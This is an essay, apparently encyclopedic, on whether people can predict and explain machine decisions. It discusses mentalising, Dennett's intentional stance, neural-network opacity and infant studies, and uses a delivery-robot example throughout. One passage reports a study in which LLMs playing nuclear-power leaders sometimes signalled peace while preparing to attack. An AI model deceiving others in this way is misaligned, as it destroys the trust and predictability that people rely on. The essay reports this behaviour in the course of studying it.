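# Can humans understand machine decisions that are made differently from their own?

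## What it takes to understand another agent's decisions

People anticipate one another mostly by working out what the other person believes, wants and intends. Psychologists and philosophers call this mentalising, though "theory of mind", "mindreading" and "folk psychology" are names for roughly the same ability. People now also have to anticipate machines' decisions, such as which way a vehicle will turn, which loan application a program will refuse, or what a chatbot will do with an instruction. A machine may sense the world differently from a person, pursue different goals and reach its decisions by different steps. Researchers disagree about whether mentalising can still work on such a machine, partly because philosophers of mind have never settled how people mentalise about each other.

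### A delivery robot and a glass wall

An invented example helps to distinguish these differences. A robot carries parcels between two wings of an office building. It steers by laser ranging (lidar), timing the return of light pulses to mark each square of a floor map as free or occupied. There are three routes to the other wing. The carpeted lounge takes 50 seconds but uses 10 per cent of the battery, because the wheels drag on carpet. The atrium takes 60 seconds and uses 4 per cent, and a back corridor takes 80 seconds and uses 5 per cent. The robot's program gives each route one penalty point per second and three per percentage point of battery, so the lounge gets 80 points, the atrium 72 and the corridor 95. The robot sets off across the atrium. But builders put up a glass wall there over the weekend, and the robot drives straight at it.

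An onlooker may be puzzled that the robot has passed up the quickest route and that it is heading for a wall anyone can see. These have separate explanations. The robot avoids the lounge because its goals include saving battery as well as time, and it heads for the wall because of what its sensors detect or miss. Real robots have this sensing problem too. *GlassGuard* (2026), a system for mapping panes of glass, explains that laser light may pass through the glass, reflect as from a mirror or return too weakly, which leaves phantom points on the map or no obstacle at all. Even purpose-built detectors miss some panes. *TOPGN* (2024), which looks for transparent obstacles in lidar data, has trouble with very thin or sharply angled ones, and a robot that relies on it could then get stuck or collide.

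The remaining difference is how the robot turns its map and penalty points into a route. It searches, extending partial routes square by square, adding up their points, and dropping any route that can no longer beat the best one so far. A person crossing the same building follows a sign or goes the way she went yesterday.

An engineer could alter each of these without changing the others. If she adds a sensor that detects glass, the robot rules out the atrium and takes the lounge, at 80 points. If she instead sets the points for battery use to zero, the robot still can't detect glass, but it takes the lounge because that route is quickest. Someone who only sees the robot rolling over the carpet can't tell which change she made. And if she replaces the search with a stored table of best routes, computed in advance from the same map and point values, the robot reasons differently but makes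 the same decision.

We naturally say that the robot "believes" the atrium is open. For now, this need only mean that its map marks those squares as free and that it uses the map to plan.

### Two accounts of how people do it

*Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) gives a stock example of mentalising, in which Steve wants a banana and believes there are none at home but some at the local grocery. Anyone who knows this can explain why Steve has just left the house, predict where he is going, and meet him there. *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) sets out the usual view that this takes at least three abilities. The observer has to ascribe attitudes such as belief and desire, ascribe their contents (that the grocery has bananas), and grasp how the attitudes bear on one another. The third ability is needed because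 neither the desire nor the belief would send Steve to the shop without the other.

The observer must also keep what she knows apart from what the other agent knows. Psychologists test this with the false-belief task. In its best-known version, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, a child watches a puppet called Sally put a toy in one place and leave the room. A second puppet, Anne, moves the toy, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it. Four- and five-year-olds have little difficulty answering that she will look where she left it, whereas three-year-olds typically point to where the toy is now. An adult predicting what the robot in the atrium will do faces much the same problem, because she knows the wall is there but must base her prediction on a map that omits it.

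On one account, people understand another agent's decisions through simulation. They imagine themselves in the other's place and use their own mind as the model. For example, a chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move imagines sitting on the other side of the board, adopts the opponent's aims and probable beliefs about the position, and decides what she would play. She then expects the opponent to make that move. Defenders of this account argue that simulation requires much less knowledge, because the player can use her own ability to make decisions and doesn't need separate knowledge of how decisions are made.

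The rival account is theory-based mentalising, in which the observer applies general knowledge of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Suppose a neighbour wants a copy of *The New York Times* and believes he can buy one at a certain newsagent's. Other things being equal, someone who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about will decide on that action. The observer can therefore predict that the neighbour will go to the newsagent's without imagining being him. Philosophers who hold this view call it the theory-theory, and they usually add that the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to state it.

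The philosophers Stich and Nichols compared the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. One is to calculate from the plane's specifications and the laws of aerodynamics, and the other is to build a model and test it. Someone simulating another person doesn't have to build a model, because they serve as the model themselves.

Simulating another agent means using one's own mind as a model of it, which is a problem with machines because a model is only as good as its likeness to the original. Daniel Dennett raised a version of this objection against simulation in general. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, everything that comes to mind will depend on what he knows of physics, so he is really using a theory. He asked why pretending to be another person should be any different. Jane Heal and Alvin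 Goldman, two of the main defenders of simulation, replied that people are relevantly similar to one another, as people and bridges are not, so one person can run another's process in themselves without any theory of it. This is a good reply for people, but in making it they concede that a theory has to guide any attempt to simulate a radically different system. A delivery robot is more like a person than a bridge is, since it has something like information and something like aims, but the two sides would dispute how much likeness is enough.

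People who simulate another agent's thinking also get no warning when that agent is unlike them. Frank Jackson objected to Heal and Goldman that a simulator must at least assume that other people resemble her, which would already be a piece of theory. One answer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simulation, is that the resemblance only has to exist and nobody needs to know about it. That may keep simulation separate from theory, but it also means that people can simulate a robot as readily as a colleague and get an answer either way. People do apply mental terms freely. In a 1944 study described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heider and Simmel showed participants animated geometric shapes, and almost all of them described the shapes as agents with motives and purposes.

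Simulation is prone to egocentric errors because a simulator ascribes her own state of mind to the other agent by default, and setting aside her own beliefs and preferences takes effort. The onlooker who thinks the robot will stop because there's a wall has made this mistake. She can correct it by imagining that she believes the atrium is open, and her own reasoning will then lead her to the right prediction. But she could not have worked out by simulation that she should start from that belief, because that required knowing something about lasers and glass.

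Theory-based mentalising seems to escape the difficulty, because principles about beliefs and desires do not specify what kind of creature has them, and an observer can replace a principle that fails. For example, theory-theorists hold that people use a rule that someone with working eyes who looks at an object in good light will see it. This rule fails for the robot and the glass wall, but an observer who knows about lidar can replace it with a better one.

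It is less clear whether people actually have a theory that is so easy to repair. Stephen Stich argued in the 1980s that everyday psychology depends on similarity, because people decide what others believe partly by how far those others resemble them. He concluded that it is unfit to predict exotic subjects, by which he meant young children and animals. There is some evidence that likeness matters even among adults. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, point to the "double empathy problem", in which autistic people seem to read each other fairly well, as do non-autistic people, but each group has difficulty reading the other. An AI system differs from people even more, since it has other sensors, a very different "brain", and no need for food or water. Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest that people should learn a "theory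 of AI mind", that is, how a particular system reasons, functions and acts. They think it would be far trickier to design a system so human-like that ordinary mentalising fits it.

Many theorists now think that people use both methods, and Heal has proposed a division of labour between them that helps in understanding the robot. In her view, simulation handles steps that make sense given what someone thinks, as when a person who wants sushi and believes that a certain restaurant delivers it decides to call. Simulation doesn't help predict how a drug will affect someone's state of mind, because the connection is merely causal and one has to know about the drug. The robot presents both kinds of problem. Given its map and scoring, anyone can see that 72 points is better than 80 or 95 and choose the atrium on its behalf. Explaining why the glass is missing from the map requires knowledge of the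 cause, just as predicting the drug's effect requires knowledge of the drug.

### Four things that "understand" can mean

Understanding the robot might mean being able to predict its next action, which does not always require mentalising. A caretaker who has watched the robot cross the atrium every morning for a month can say where it will go tomorrow, even if he has never heard of its battery. Programs can also predict people this way. Maia, a chess program trained on human games, correctly predicts a human player's next move about half the time in positions with several sensible options. Van der Meulen and colleagues note that it does so without any explicit reflection on the player's state of mind.

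We explain an action by reasons when we name the beliefs and goals that made it sensible. The robot crossed the atrium because its map showed open floor and its planner ranked that route best. Theory-theorists have generally treated prediction and explanation as symmetrical, with the same mental states used to predict an action beforehand and explain it afterward. The philosopher Kristin Andrews has challenged this view, and the robot example gives her some support. The caretaker can predict what the robot will do without being able to explain it, while an onlooker who had no idea what it would do may explain the collision well once she has seen it.

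Knowing an agent's reasons can still improve predictions of what it will do. In *Knowing me, knowing you*, Cuzzolin, Morelli and colleagues (2020) discuss the reverse problem of getting machines to reason about people's mental states. They give the example of a self-driving car passing children on their way to school. The children spot an ice-cream van across the road and dart out. A system that extrapolates from how they have been walking will miss this, but one that takes account of what children want might predict it.

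Following the steps that produced a decision is harder still. Van der Meulen and colleagues illustrate the difference between the behavioural and mechanistic levels with a person who opens a door for a colleague. She may have reasoned about what the colleague wants, or she may always open doors, and no observer can tell which. Similarly, one explanation by reasons fits both the robot that searches for its route and the robot that looks it up in a table, so the explanation can't be used to tell them apart. Human decisions pose this problem too. In *Explaining Our Actions* (2025), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in its entry on the theory-theory, Peter Carruthers argues that the belief-and-desire model deals badly with habits, fast skilled performance and many actions that spring from emotion.

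Finally, understanding an agent might mean knowing what it is like to be that agent. No human knows how it feels to navigate by echo, as bats do, but we can still understand why bats make some mistakes. Science News' *Why bats crash into windows* reports that when Stefan Greif and his colleagues flew greater mouse-eared bats down a tunnel containing a smooth vertical metal plate, 19 of the 21 hit the plate at least once. A smooth surface acts as an acoustic mirror, so the bat takes its path to be clear. The robot has similar trouble with glass, and we can understand why whether or not there is anything it is like to be a robot.

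The dispute over machine decisions therefore concerns the other three: prediction, explanation by reasons, and a grasp of the steps. The disagreement is about which of these people need and whether they can have one without the others. Someone who just wants to stay out of the robot's way may only need to predict what it will do. An inspector deciding whether to allow it in a hospital, among glass doors and patients on crutches, might want to know much more.

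Some argue that people cannot understand machine decisions, because mentalising depends on a likeness that machines lack, and because machines are so opaque that people cannot follow the steps from input to decision even with full access to them. Others hold that an observer can predict a machine's decisions and give reasons for them by asking what a rational agent with its goals and information would do, a method Dennett named the intentional stance. Still others hold that neither likeness nor rationality is a reliable guide, and that people must examine a machine's internal workings to find out how it decides.

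## The argument that machine decisions are closed to human understanding

Neither unlikeness nor opacity is enough alone to close machine decisions to human understanding. Someone who can't put herself in a machine's place might still study its workings, and someone who can't study its workings might still put herself in its place, as she does with a colleague. The argument is strongest when it blocks both routes:

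1. People predict one another's decisions by relying on a make-up they share, which includes their needs, their senses and their ways of reasoning.
2. Machines do not share this make-up. They have other motives, other sensors and other ways of getting from information to a decision.
3. An observer who cannot rely on a shared make-up could predict a machine only by inspecting its workings.
4. The most capable machines are opaque, so inspecting them does not help.
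5. Mentalising therefore fails on these machines, and nothing can make up for the failure.

Few people who make this argument state the third premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because humans might be able to predict a machine without being like it or inspecting it. Theory-based mentalising is one obvious way they might do so.

The argument also does not apply to many machines. An engineer can read the delivery robot's penalty points and follow its search, so the robot is not opaque. The dispute is mainly about neural networks, which consist of simple connected units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, called parameters or weights, until the network's outputs fit the training examples, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand.

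Mark Bailey's 2023 Scientific American article, *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, gives a popular version of the argument. Bailey calls AI systems "alien minds". He writes that people can largely predict each other because they share the human experience, which AI lacks. He adds that people can't inspect how AI systems reach their decisions either, since many of the most powerful systems have trillions of parameters. His example is a self-driving car that must either hit a small child who has run into the road or swerve and perhaps injure its passengers. A human driver would also find this choice hard but could explain it afterwards, and Bailey thinks such explanations support trust. The car can't explain its choice, and it might treat hitting the child as the best option, while most drivers would instinctively avoid the child.

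Bailey moves too quickly from "nobody can explain the car's choice" to "nobody can predict it". The caretaker knew the delivery robot's route without being able to explain it, and a passenger couldn't predict which way a human driver would swerve, however well the driver explained it later. Bailey's remark about instinct is more convincing. We count on drivers to recoil instinctively from hitting a child, but we have no grounds to expect this of a machine unless someone has built or trained it to do so.

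### Reading an enemy's machines

The argument has supporters in strategic studies, where a leader who misreads the other side may start a war. Deterrence works by persuading an adversary that an action would bring it more harm than benefit, so each side has to judge what the other fears and how it will take a threat. Kenneth Payne, who studies the psychology of strategy at King's College London, thinks that nuclear weapons did not change this because people still made the decisions. According to an Air University Press review of his 2018 book, he points out that Kennedy and Khrushchev still needed theory of mind in the Cuban missile crisis. He expects AI to be different, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that it does not decide as people do, that game-playing programs already make "altogether inhuman moves", and that military systems may do the same.

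Payne (2019), in *AI Arms and Influence*, imagines two AI systems facing each other in a crisis, each able to escalate by itself. He writes that it would be foolish to assume that a familiar human intelligence is at work in them. They would weigh the odds, but they would not be intimidated or fearful as people are, so it is unclear when either would back down. Their owners couldn't find out by inspecting them, because both systems are black boxes.

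Another example in the same essay suggests the opposite. Jaguar Land Rover designed a self-driving car with large cartoon eyes that turn towards a pedestrian who is about to cross. The car detects people with other sensors, not with the eyes. Payne argues that the eyes make pedestrians less sure of themselves. Without them, anyone who knew that the car met the standard for public roads could be fairly certain it would stop, and people would step out in front of it all the time. So this machine is easier to predict than a human driver, and pedestrians predict it less well when they treat it as human.

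RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame on these questions for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. According to an account from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, China's AI ordered a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side was bewildered and saw no point in it. The blockade failed, China switched to unrestricted submarine operations, and the game ended after a missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets.

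People failed to make sense of a machine's decision here, but this is weak evidence that they couldn't have understood it. A wargame depends on its players and tells us little about what a real AI would order. Human adversaries baffle each other too, and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article attributes the difficulty of deterrence to the difficulty of understanding others. RAND attributes inadvertent escalation in the game to the speed of the autonomous systems, which is a separate problem from their strangeness. It also advises that deterrence now requires understanding along "additional pathways", which one would not expect if machine decisions were closed to human understanding. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, similarly predicts that intelligence about how rival states use AI will become more valuable.

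Payne (2021), in *Minds Make Strategy*, held that AI, unlike people, makes no attempt to understand the minds of other actors. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes a different kind of machine. He set three large language models (LLMs) against each other as leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model had to assess its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then choose a public signal and a private action. The models wrote at length about what the other side believed and how it would interpret their signals, and they sometimes signalled peace while preparing to attack.

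This weakens the claim that machines and people reason in wholly different ways, at least if the models' written reasoning shows how they actually decided. Payne says that the models produced these assessments unprompted and that reporting them is "direct observation". But he instructed them to reason about their opponent before acting, and he directly observed only the text they wrote. Humanlike written reasoning also didn't make the models easy to predict. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline, so a rival who had judged it by the open-ended games would have misjudged it badly in the games with a deadline.

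### Lions, bats and forms of life

A well-known remark by Wittgenstein seems to support the argument. He wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Shortly before this, he describes people who arrive in a country with entirely strange traditions and may fail to understand the inhabitants even after mastering their language. He adds that this isn't because they don't know what the inhabitants are saying to themselves. In Wittgenstein's view, words have their meaning within the activities people share, which he called a form of life, and someone outside those activities may know all the words and still not understand the people who use them.

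Wittgenstein's remark about the lion is a useful warning about chatbots. An LLM has learned its words from human writing, but it hasn't eaten, worked for a living or lost a friend. If it writes that it is sorry, a reader shouldn't assume that it will do what sorry people do. But Wittgenstein doesn't say that we couldn't predict the lion, and anyone who lives near lions knows to keep away from one with cubs. He also denies that the trouble in understanding the people of the strange country comes from something hidden inside them, so his remark doesn't support the premise about opacity.

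Some go further and argue that it is meaningless to say a machine believes something. When we say that a child knows how to count, we place what she has just done in a wide and varied pattern of behavior. We expect her to lay four forks for four people, notice when one is missing, and object if someone skips a number. We are sure she can count when nothing else could explain what she does. Trained systems go wrong in ways that nobody expects, so we can never rule out other explanations of what they do. They also take no part in human life, so the wider pattern is missing. On this view, a lending program that printed "I believed that this applicant was a poor risk" would be printing meaningless words.

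That seems too strong. An onlooker who says the delivery robot believes the atrium is open can predict that it will try the same way with the next parcel, and that it will change its route once someone marks the glass wall on its map. A person with the same belief would also send visitors that way and be embarrassed afterwards. The robot's pattern of behaviour is narrower, but attributing the belief to it still helps predict what it will do. Testing a more complicated machine would show how wide its pattern is.

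Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that we could know the facts about a bat's nervous system without knowing what it is like to be a bat, and that imagining ourselves with webbed arms and a diet of insects shows only what it would be like for us to live that way. He also held that we can ascribe an experience to another creature only if we are similar enough to it to take up its point of view, and that we should expect less success the more it differs from us. This closely resembles the premise about shared make-up, but Nagel was writing about experience, and the bat-tunnel researchers could explain the collisions without sharing the bats' experience.

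### Three grades of opacity

This argument concerns systems that remain opaque even when an observer can inspect the whole system, unlike those that are hard to understand only because their owners keep them secret. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli distinguishes three kinds of access to a system, each harder to achieve than the last: tractability, intelligibility and fathomability.

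A system is fathomable if a person can take it in all at once, working through every calculation from the inputs to the output in a reasonable time. Zerilli's example is simple linear regression, which adds up a few weighted inputs. Suppose a lender's program gives an applicant two points for every thousand pounds of monthly income, subtracts three for every missed payment, and approves anyone with at least five points. An applicant who earns £4,000 a month and has missed two payments gets 8 − 6 = 2 points, so the program refuses her. She can check the sum herself and see that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment.

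A system is intelligible if a person can inspect it, even if she can't hold it all in her head. In a random forest, for example, hundreds of decision trees each sort applicants by a series of questions, such as whether they earn more than £3,000, and then vote. An auditor can follow any one tree. She will lose track long before she finishes 500 of them, but only because human memory and attention are limited.

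Every technical system is at least tractable, because it consists of definite operations that someone could write down and carry out. A deep neural network, such as the convolutional networks that classify images, is merely tractable. In the lender's program, a missed payment always subtracts three points. In a network, it might greatly hurt one applicant's chances and not affect another's, depending on age, job and many other inputs, and these effects pass through many layers of units. An auditor could check any single multiplication but couldn't say what most of them contribute to the refusal.

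Zerilli connects this with a distinction the psychologist David Marr drew in 1977. Marr thought that some phenomena arise from many processes acting at once "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If a network works this way, the only complete account of its decision is the whole computation.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that nobody, not even a superintelligence, could ever build a theory of a large network that is simple enough to reason with. He compares the network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a vast table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, we know 120 entries are right, but any other entry might be wrong. In the same way, a network that handles one request safely might do something dangerous with a slightly different one, and the only way to find out is to run it.

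This is a good argument against guarantees, which Worden wants from an engineering theory, but it's much weaker against prediction. Worden stipulates that his table has no structure, whereas training adjusts the same weights to fit many examples together, which can create regularities. A system with a long full description can also have a short, useful one. Nobody can track the molecules in a car tyre, but we can all predict that the pressure will rise on a hot day. Worden even allows that a network might safely drive a taxi if its expected safety is better than a human driver's, which would make no sense if we couldn't use a driving record to predict anything about the next trip.

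### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli lists human beings among the systems that are tractable but neither intelligible nor fathomable. If anything, people are harder to understand than machines, because nobody can copy a brain, alter it and run it again, as an engineer can with a network.

Some people treat opacity as a sufficient reason for mentalising to fail. *What should I say?* (Adkins, 2024) gives the black-box nature of AI as one reason people can't form a theory of mind for it. Adkins received 101 responses to a survey that compared talking to AI with talking to a close friend. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents gave an average of −0.57 to the statement that interacting with an AI feels natural. But respondents can't see inside their friends either. The survey did not compare people who knew more and less about how the system works, and Adkins points out that an AI has no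 face or body language, which might explain the result equally well.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) points out that we have almost no access to the processes in other people's heads. Yet we predict what strangers will do, work out what they know and make plans with them, without estimating what their neurons are doing. The paper therefore proposes judging someone's understanding of an agent by how much it helps with tasks such as prediction and planning, not by how closely it matches the agent's mechanism.

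A defender of the original argument can agree that people are opaque but reply that they understand one another because they are alike, as the first premise asserts. Rebutting this reply requires a case in which an observer understands a decision-maker without being like it or inspecting its inner workings.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the moves of simple agents on a small grid, where each agent could step in one of four directions or stay put. The observer network was given some of an agent's past moves but never its program, and the researchers did not adapt the network's design to match the agents. In one experiment the agents moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for the five moves, and a number α determined how evenly the agents in a population spread their moves. After one observed move, the best estimate of the chance that the agent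 will repeat it is (1 + α)/(1 + 5α). With α at 0.01 this is about 96 per cent, because nearly every agent makes one move almost every time. With α at 3 it is 25 per cent. The observer network came close to the best possible predictions for the population it had trained on. It did less well on agents from other populations, but a network trained on a mixture of populations learned to take account of the differences.

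These agents are far simpler than the machines in dispute, and the observer was a network, not a person. Still, the experiment separates being like an agent from having experience of its kind, which the first premise treats as the same thing. The observer didn't have to be like the agents, but it did need experience of that kind of agent, and the wrong experience misled it.

Peters reports in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022) that Zerilli and several colleagues made a charge of double standards in 2019. They argued that people are often mistaken about their real motives and invent reasons afterwards, so it would be unfair to demand a full causal account from machines when we accept much less from each other. Others have supported this argument with experiments on "choice blindness". Researchers asked participants to pick the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of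 hand to show them the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

Peters accepts these findings but thinks the critics have overlooked that when people give a reason, they also commit themselves to it. Suppose a recruiter says she turned down an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone equally inexperienced, her colleagues will call her inconsistent, so she has a motive to keep to the reason she gave. Even if it wasn't her real reason at first, it can become one, and other people can then use it to predict her decisions.

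Some evidence supports this. In follow-up experiments, participants who had defended the wrong face later chose that face when they saw the pair again. In another study, researchers misled participants about which political views they had endorsed, and many still held the swapped view a week later, especially if they had argued for it.

The programs that explain neural networks have no such effect on the networks. A well-known one, LIME, changes the inputs slightly, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. For a system that diagnoses illness, it might print "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". This explanation does not change how the diagnostic network works. Peters adds that if the simple model did control the network, there would be little point in using the network, since people use it for its greater accuracy.

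His case is good for the systems he considers, but he overstates how well people keep to their reasons. Others seldom accuse people of inconsistency, and he infers from this that people's reports of their reasons are generally reliable. But people who fail to notice that someone has swapped their own choice may well miss inconsistencies in others. He also knew of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict decisions, and he claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent.

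LLMs complicate the contrast further. Peters assumes that one program decides and another explains, but an LLM can write its reasons first and then continue from that text, so the reasons can affect what it does next. This still falls short of commitment, because the model starts the next conversation without that text unless something carries it over, and it has no colleagues to reproach it if it acts against those reasons.

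### Which premises survive

Likeness helps people predict each other, especially when they simulate each other's thinking, but they don't rely on it alone. The pedestrian in front of Jaguar's car predicts it better by knowing what its makers built it to do than by looking into its eyes. However, people have a lifetime's experience of human beings and very little of any new machine.

The claim that machines lack our make-up needs to be made about one machine at a time, because calling them all "alien" doesn't explain how each one differs from us. A lidar robot has different senses from ours, but its preference for an efficient route is easy to understand. An LLM writes in our own language about what its rivals believe, but it is harder to say what, if anything, it wants.

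The argument's weakest premise is that only inspecting a machine's computation could make up for its lack of likeness to humans. Without following the computation, an observer can learn what the machine's sensors miss, what its designers rewarded in training, and how it behaved in many earlier cases. Much of this might help her predict the machine's decisions. How far it would help is an open question, but the argument assumes it would not be enough.

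People cannot follow the steps by which a large network reaches most of its decisions. They can't follow a brain's steps either, but that doesn't make the network less opaque. This opacity is mainly a problem for explaining decisions. Peters describes a program that predicts which convicts will reoffend, in a place where age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. A second program, used to explain the first, reports that the predictions are based on age when they are based on ethnicity. This explanation will correctly predict many of the first program's decisions, but it will fail for people whose age and ethnicity don't fit the pattern. A prisoner's lawyer would want to know that the explanation was wrong even if it had fitted every case so far.

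## The argument that machines can be predicted as rational agents

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes how a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move without inspecting its workings. She is nothing like the computer and can't follow its program. But she knows the rules, can see the board, and knows that the program plays to win, so she can look for its best move and expect it to play that one. The argument that humans can't understand machine decisions leaves out this method, because it assumes that someone unlike a machine could predict it only by inspecting its workings.

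### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett called this approach the intentional stance and compared it with two others. One is the physical stance, in which an observer predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. In principle, someone could predict a chess computer's reply this way by tracing the energy from the keyboard through every circuit, but Dennett thought the work would be enormous and pointless. People mostly take the physical stance towards broken computers, as when they predict that one full of flood water won't work.

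An observer who takes the design stance ignores what a thing is made of and assumes it will work as its designers intended. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring from how it is set, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock breaks or someone fills it with liquid helium. Taking the design stance toward a chess computer means working through its program, but Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to do this.

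The intentional stance adds the assumption that the design is good and that the computer will therefore choose the move that best serves its goals. The observer can then ignore the program as well as the circuits, which saves her a great deal of work. Like a prediction from the design stance, a prediction from the intentional stance goes wrong if the machine malfunctions, but it can also go wrong when the machine works exactly as programmed, because the program may be bad. Dennett called such predictions "very precarious" but said that they came true often enough to be useful.

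People can switch between the stances as it suits them. Someone waiting for the delivery robot takes the intentional stance when she expects it to choose the best route. The engineer takes the design stance when she reads its scoring rule, and a mechanic takes the physical stance when he finds string wound round an axle. The design stance helps much less with an opaque neural network, so the intentional stance is most attractive for the machines that seem hardest to understand.

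### How the procedure works

An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent, one that picks the action that best serves its goals given its beliefs. She first works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. She then predicts that it will do what an agent with those beliefs and goals ought to do.

Dennett says the observer should credit the agent with believing all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. A man in a crowded room could count the people wearing glasses, but he normally has no reason to, so we don't assume he knows the number. False beliefs need a special explanation, and they usually arise from true ones. Someone who wrongly believes there is a snake on the next barstool may still be right that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away, and that he seems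 to see a snake.

An observer can use this rule to explain why the delivery robot drove at the glass wall if she applies it to the robot's experience rather than her own. Most of what the robot "believes" about the atrium is true, and its one false belief follows from what its sensor registered.

Goals are harder to assign to a machine than to a person. For people, Dennett starts with a familiar list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds whatever the person believes will help achieve them. Bizarre or harmful desires need a special explanation, just as false beliefs do. The list doesn't apply to the robot, so an observer has to learn its goals from its makers or infer them from what it does. Identifying a machine's goals is easy enough when its engineers wrote down its scoring rule, but harder when it picked them up in training.

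The observer starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and lowers her estimate only if she has to. When someone does something unexpected, we usually suppose first that he didn't know something or that he cares about different things than we thought. We doubt his rationality only if neither explains what he did. People reason the same way when they see the robot hit the glass wall and conclude that it can't detect glass.

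An observer can always find some beliefs and goals that make sense of what has happened, so the method may seem too forgiving. Dennett considered the lectern he was speaking from. If it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, it should stay put, which it does. He replied that attributing these beliefs to the lectern doesn't help us predict it, because we already knew it would stay where it was and chose its beliefs to fit. Knowing the delivery robot's goals does help an observer, who can predict that it will switch to the lounge once the glass wall is on its map, whereas the caretaker would expect it to cross the atrium again.

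### What the observer has to share with the machine

Dennett replies most directly to the worry about alien minds by imagining travellers who find a distant planet inhabited by things that move about, multiply and react to events but are otherwise as unlike people as possible. If natural selection has shaped these creatures, they will usually respond to common dangers and opportunities in ways that help them survive and breed. The travellers can predict what the creatures will do by working out what is dangerous or useful to them given their constitution, which information would help them, and what they should do with it. The travellers don't have to assume that the creatures share any human hopes, pleasures or senses. Dennett says that the travellers bring only the categories of rationality, perception and action, and that perception might work by radar or cosmic rays.

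If he is right, an observer can predict a machine without resembling it or inspecting its workings. Shared needs and senses help people predict each other because they give a quick idea of what another person wants and knows, but someone who gets the same information in another way can make the same prediction. The method requires only that the machine has goals and information, and is competent at using the information to pursue the goals.

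Dennett predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians to multiply seven by five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He would make the same prediction about any Martians he could talk to, since it depends only on their being able to get the right answer and wanting to give it. The same reasoning applies to a pocket calculator.

The agent's information matters as much as its competence. Suppose psychologists reward a man for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures, and then show him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. Dennett predicts that he will press the button under the line that looks longer. Anyone who thinks the man has simply learned to respond to real lengths would have to predict that the illusion won't fool him. Predicting what the robot will do likewise requires knowing what its map shows.

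Defenders of the original argument might reply that rationality is itself part of the make-up people share. That is true, but sharing rationality makes two agents much less alike than sharing senses, needs and feelings does. The robot that searches for its route and the robot that looks it up in a table reason in different ways, and both are rational enough for this purpose because they choose the same route.

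The worry that a machine may not be rational enough has more force. Dennett trusts the aliens' rationality because natural selection has weeded out badly designed creatures, and he trusts the chess computer's because its programmers were good. The reason to trust a trained network is that training favoured whatever did well on the training examples, which is weaker evidence about unusual cases. Stephen Stich, in a paper reprinted in *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, thinks much of what Dennett says is close to the truth, but he complains of an "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality". Dennett concedes that the method gets worse as an agent's lapses from rationality multiply. An observer who finds that a creature reasons correctly about some subjects and badly about others needs a separate rule for each subject, and eventually she is just describing its design. How close LLMs are to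 this point is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to test whether the models' answers are coherent enough for us to ascribe beliefs to them.

### Infants who expect shapes to take the short way

Infants seem to understand what circles moving on a screen are doing, which suggests that likeness isn't essential to understanding an agent. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed infants an animation in which a small circle reached a large one by jumping over a rectangle. They repeated it until the infants lost interest, then took the rectangle away. The small circle now either made the same jump with nothing in the way or went straight to the large circle. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) reports that infants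 of 9 and 12 months looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. They seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest path available.

The researchers also showed other infants the same jump with the obstacle behind the moving ball, where it blocked nothing. The jump was then inefficient from the start, and these infants did not seem to treat the second ball as the jump's goal. So the result depends on whether the jump is an efficient way to reach the second ball, and a general preference for straight lines wouldn't explain it.

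According to Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, one-year-olds can infer an action, its goal or the physical obstacles from the other two. In one animation, a large ball chased a small one and had to detour around two barriers because the gap between them was too narrow for it. The infants never saw it catch the small ball. When the experimenters widened the gap, the infants looked longer if the large ball still took the detour, so they had apparently inferred its goal. Wagner and Carey, in *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, also found that infants can infer the rational ending of a movement towards a goal.

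In another of Csibra's experiments, a ball jumped as if over something hidden behind a screen. When the experimenters removed the screen, the infants looked longer if there was nothing there, which suggests that they had inferred an obstacle from the jump alone. Similarly, a visitor who sees the delivery robot steer round an apparently empty patch of floor infers that something is in the way.

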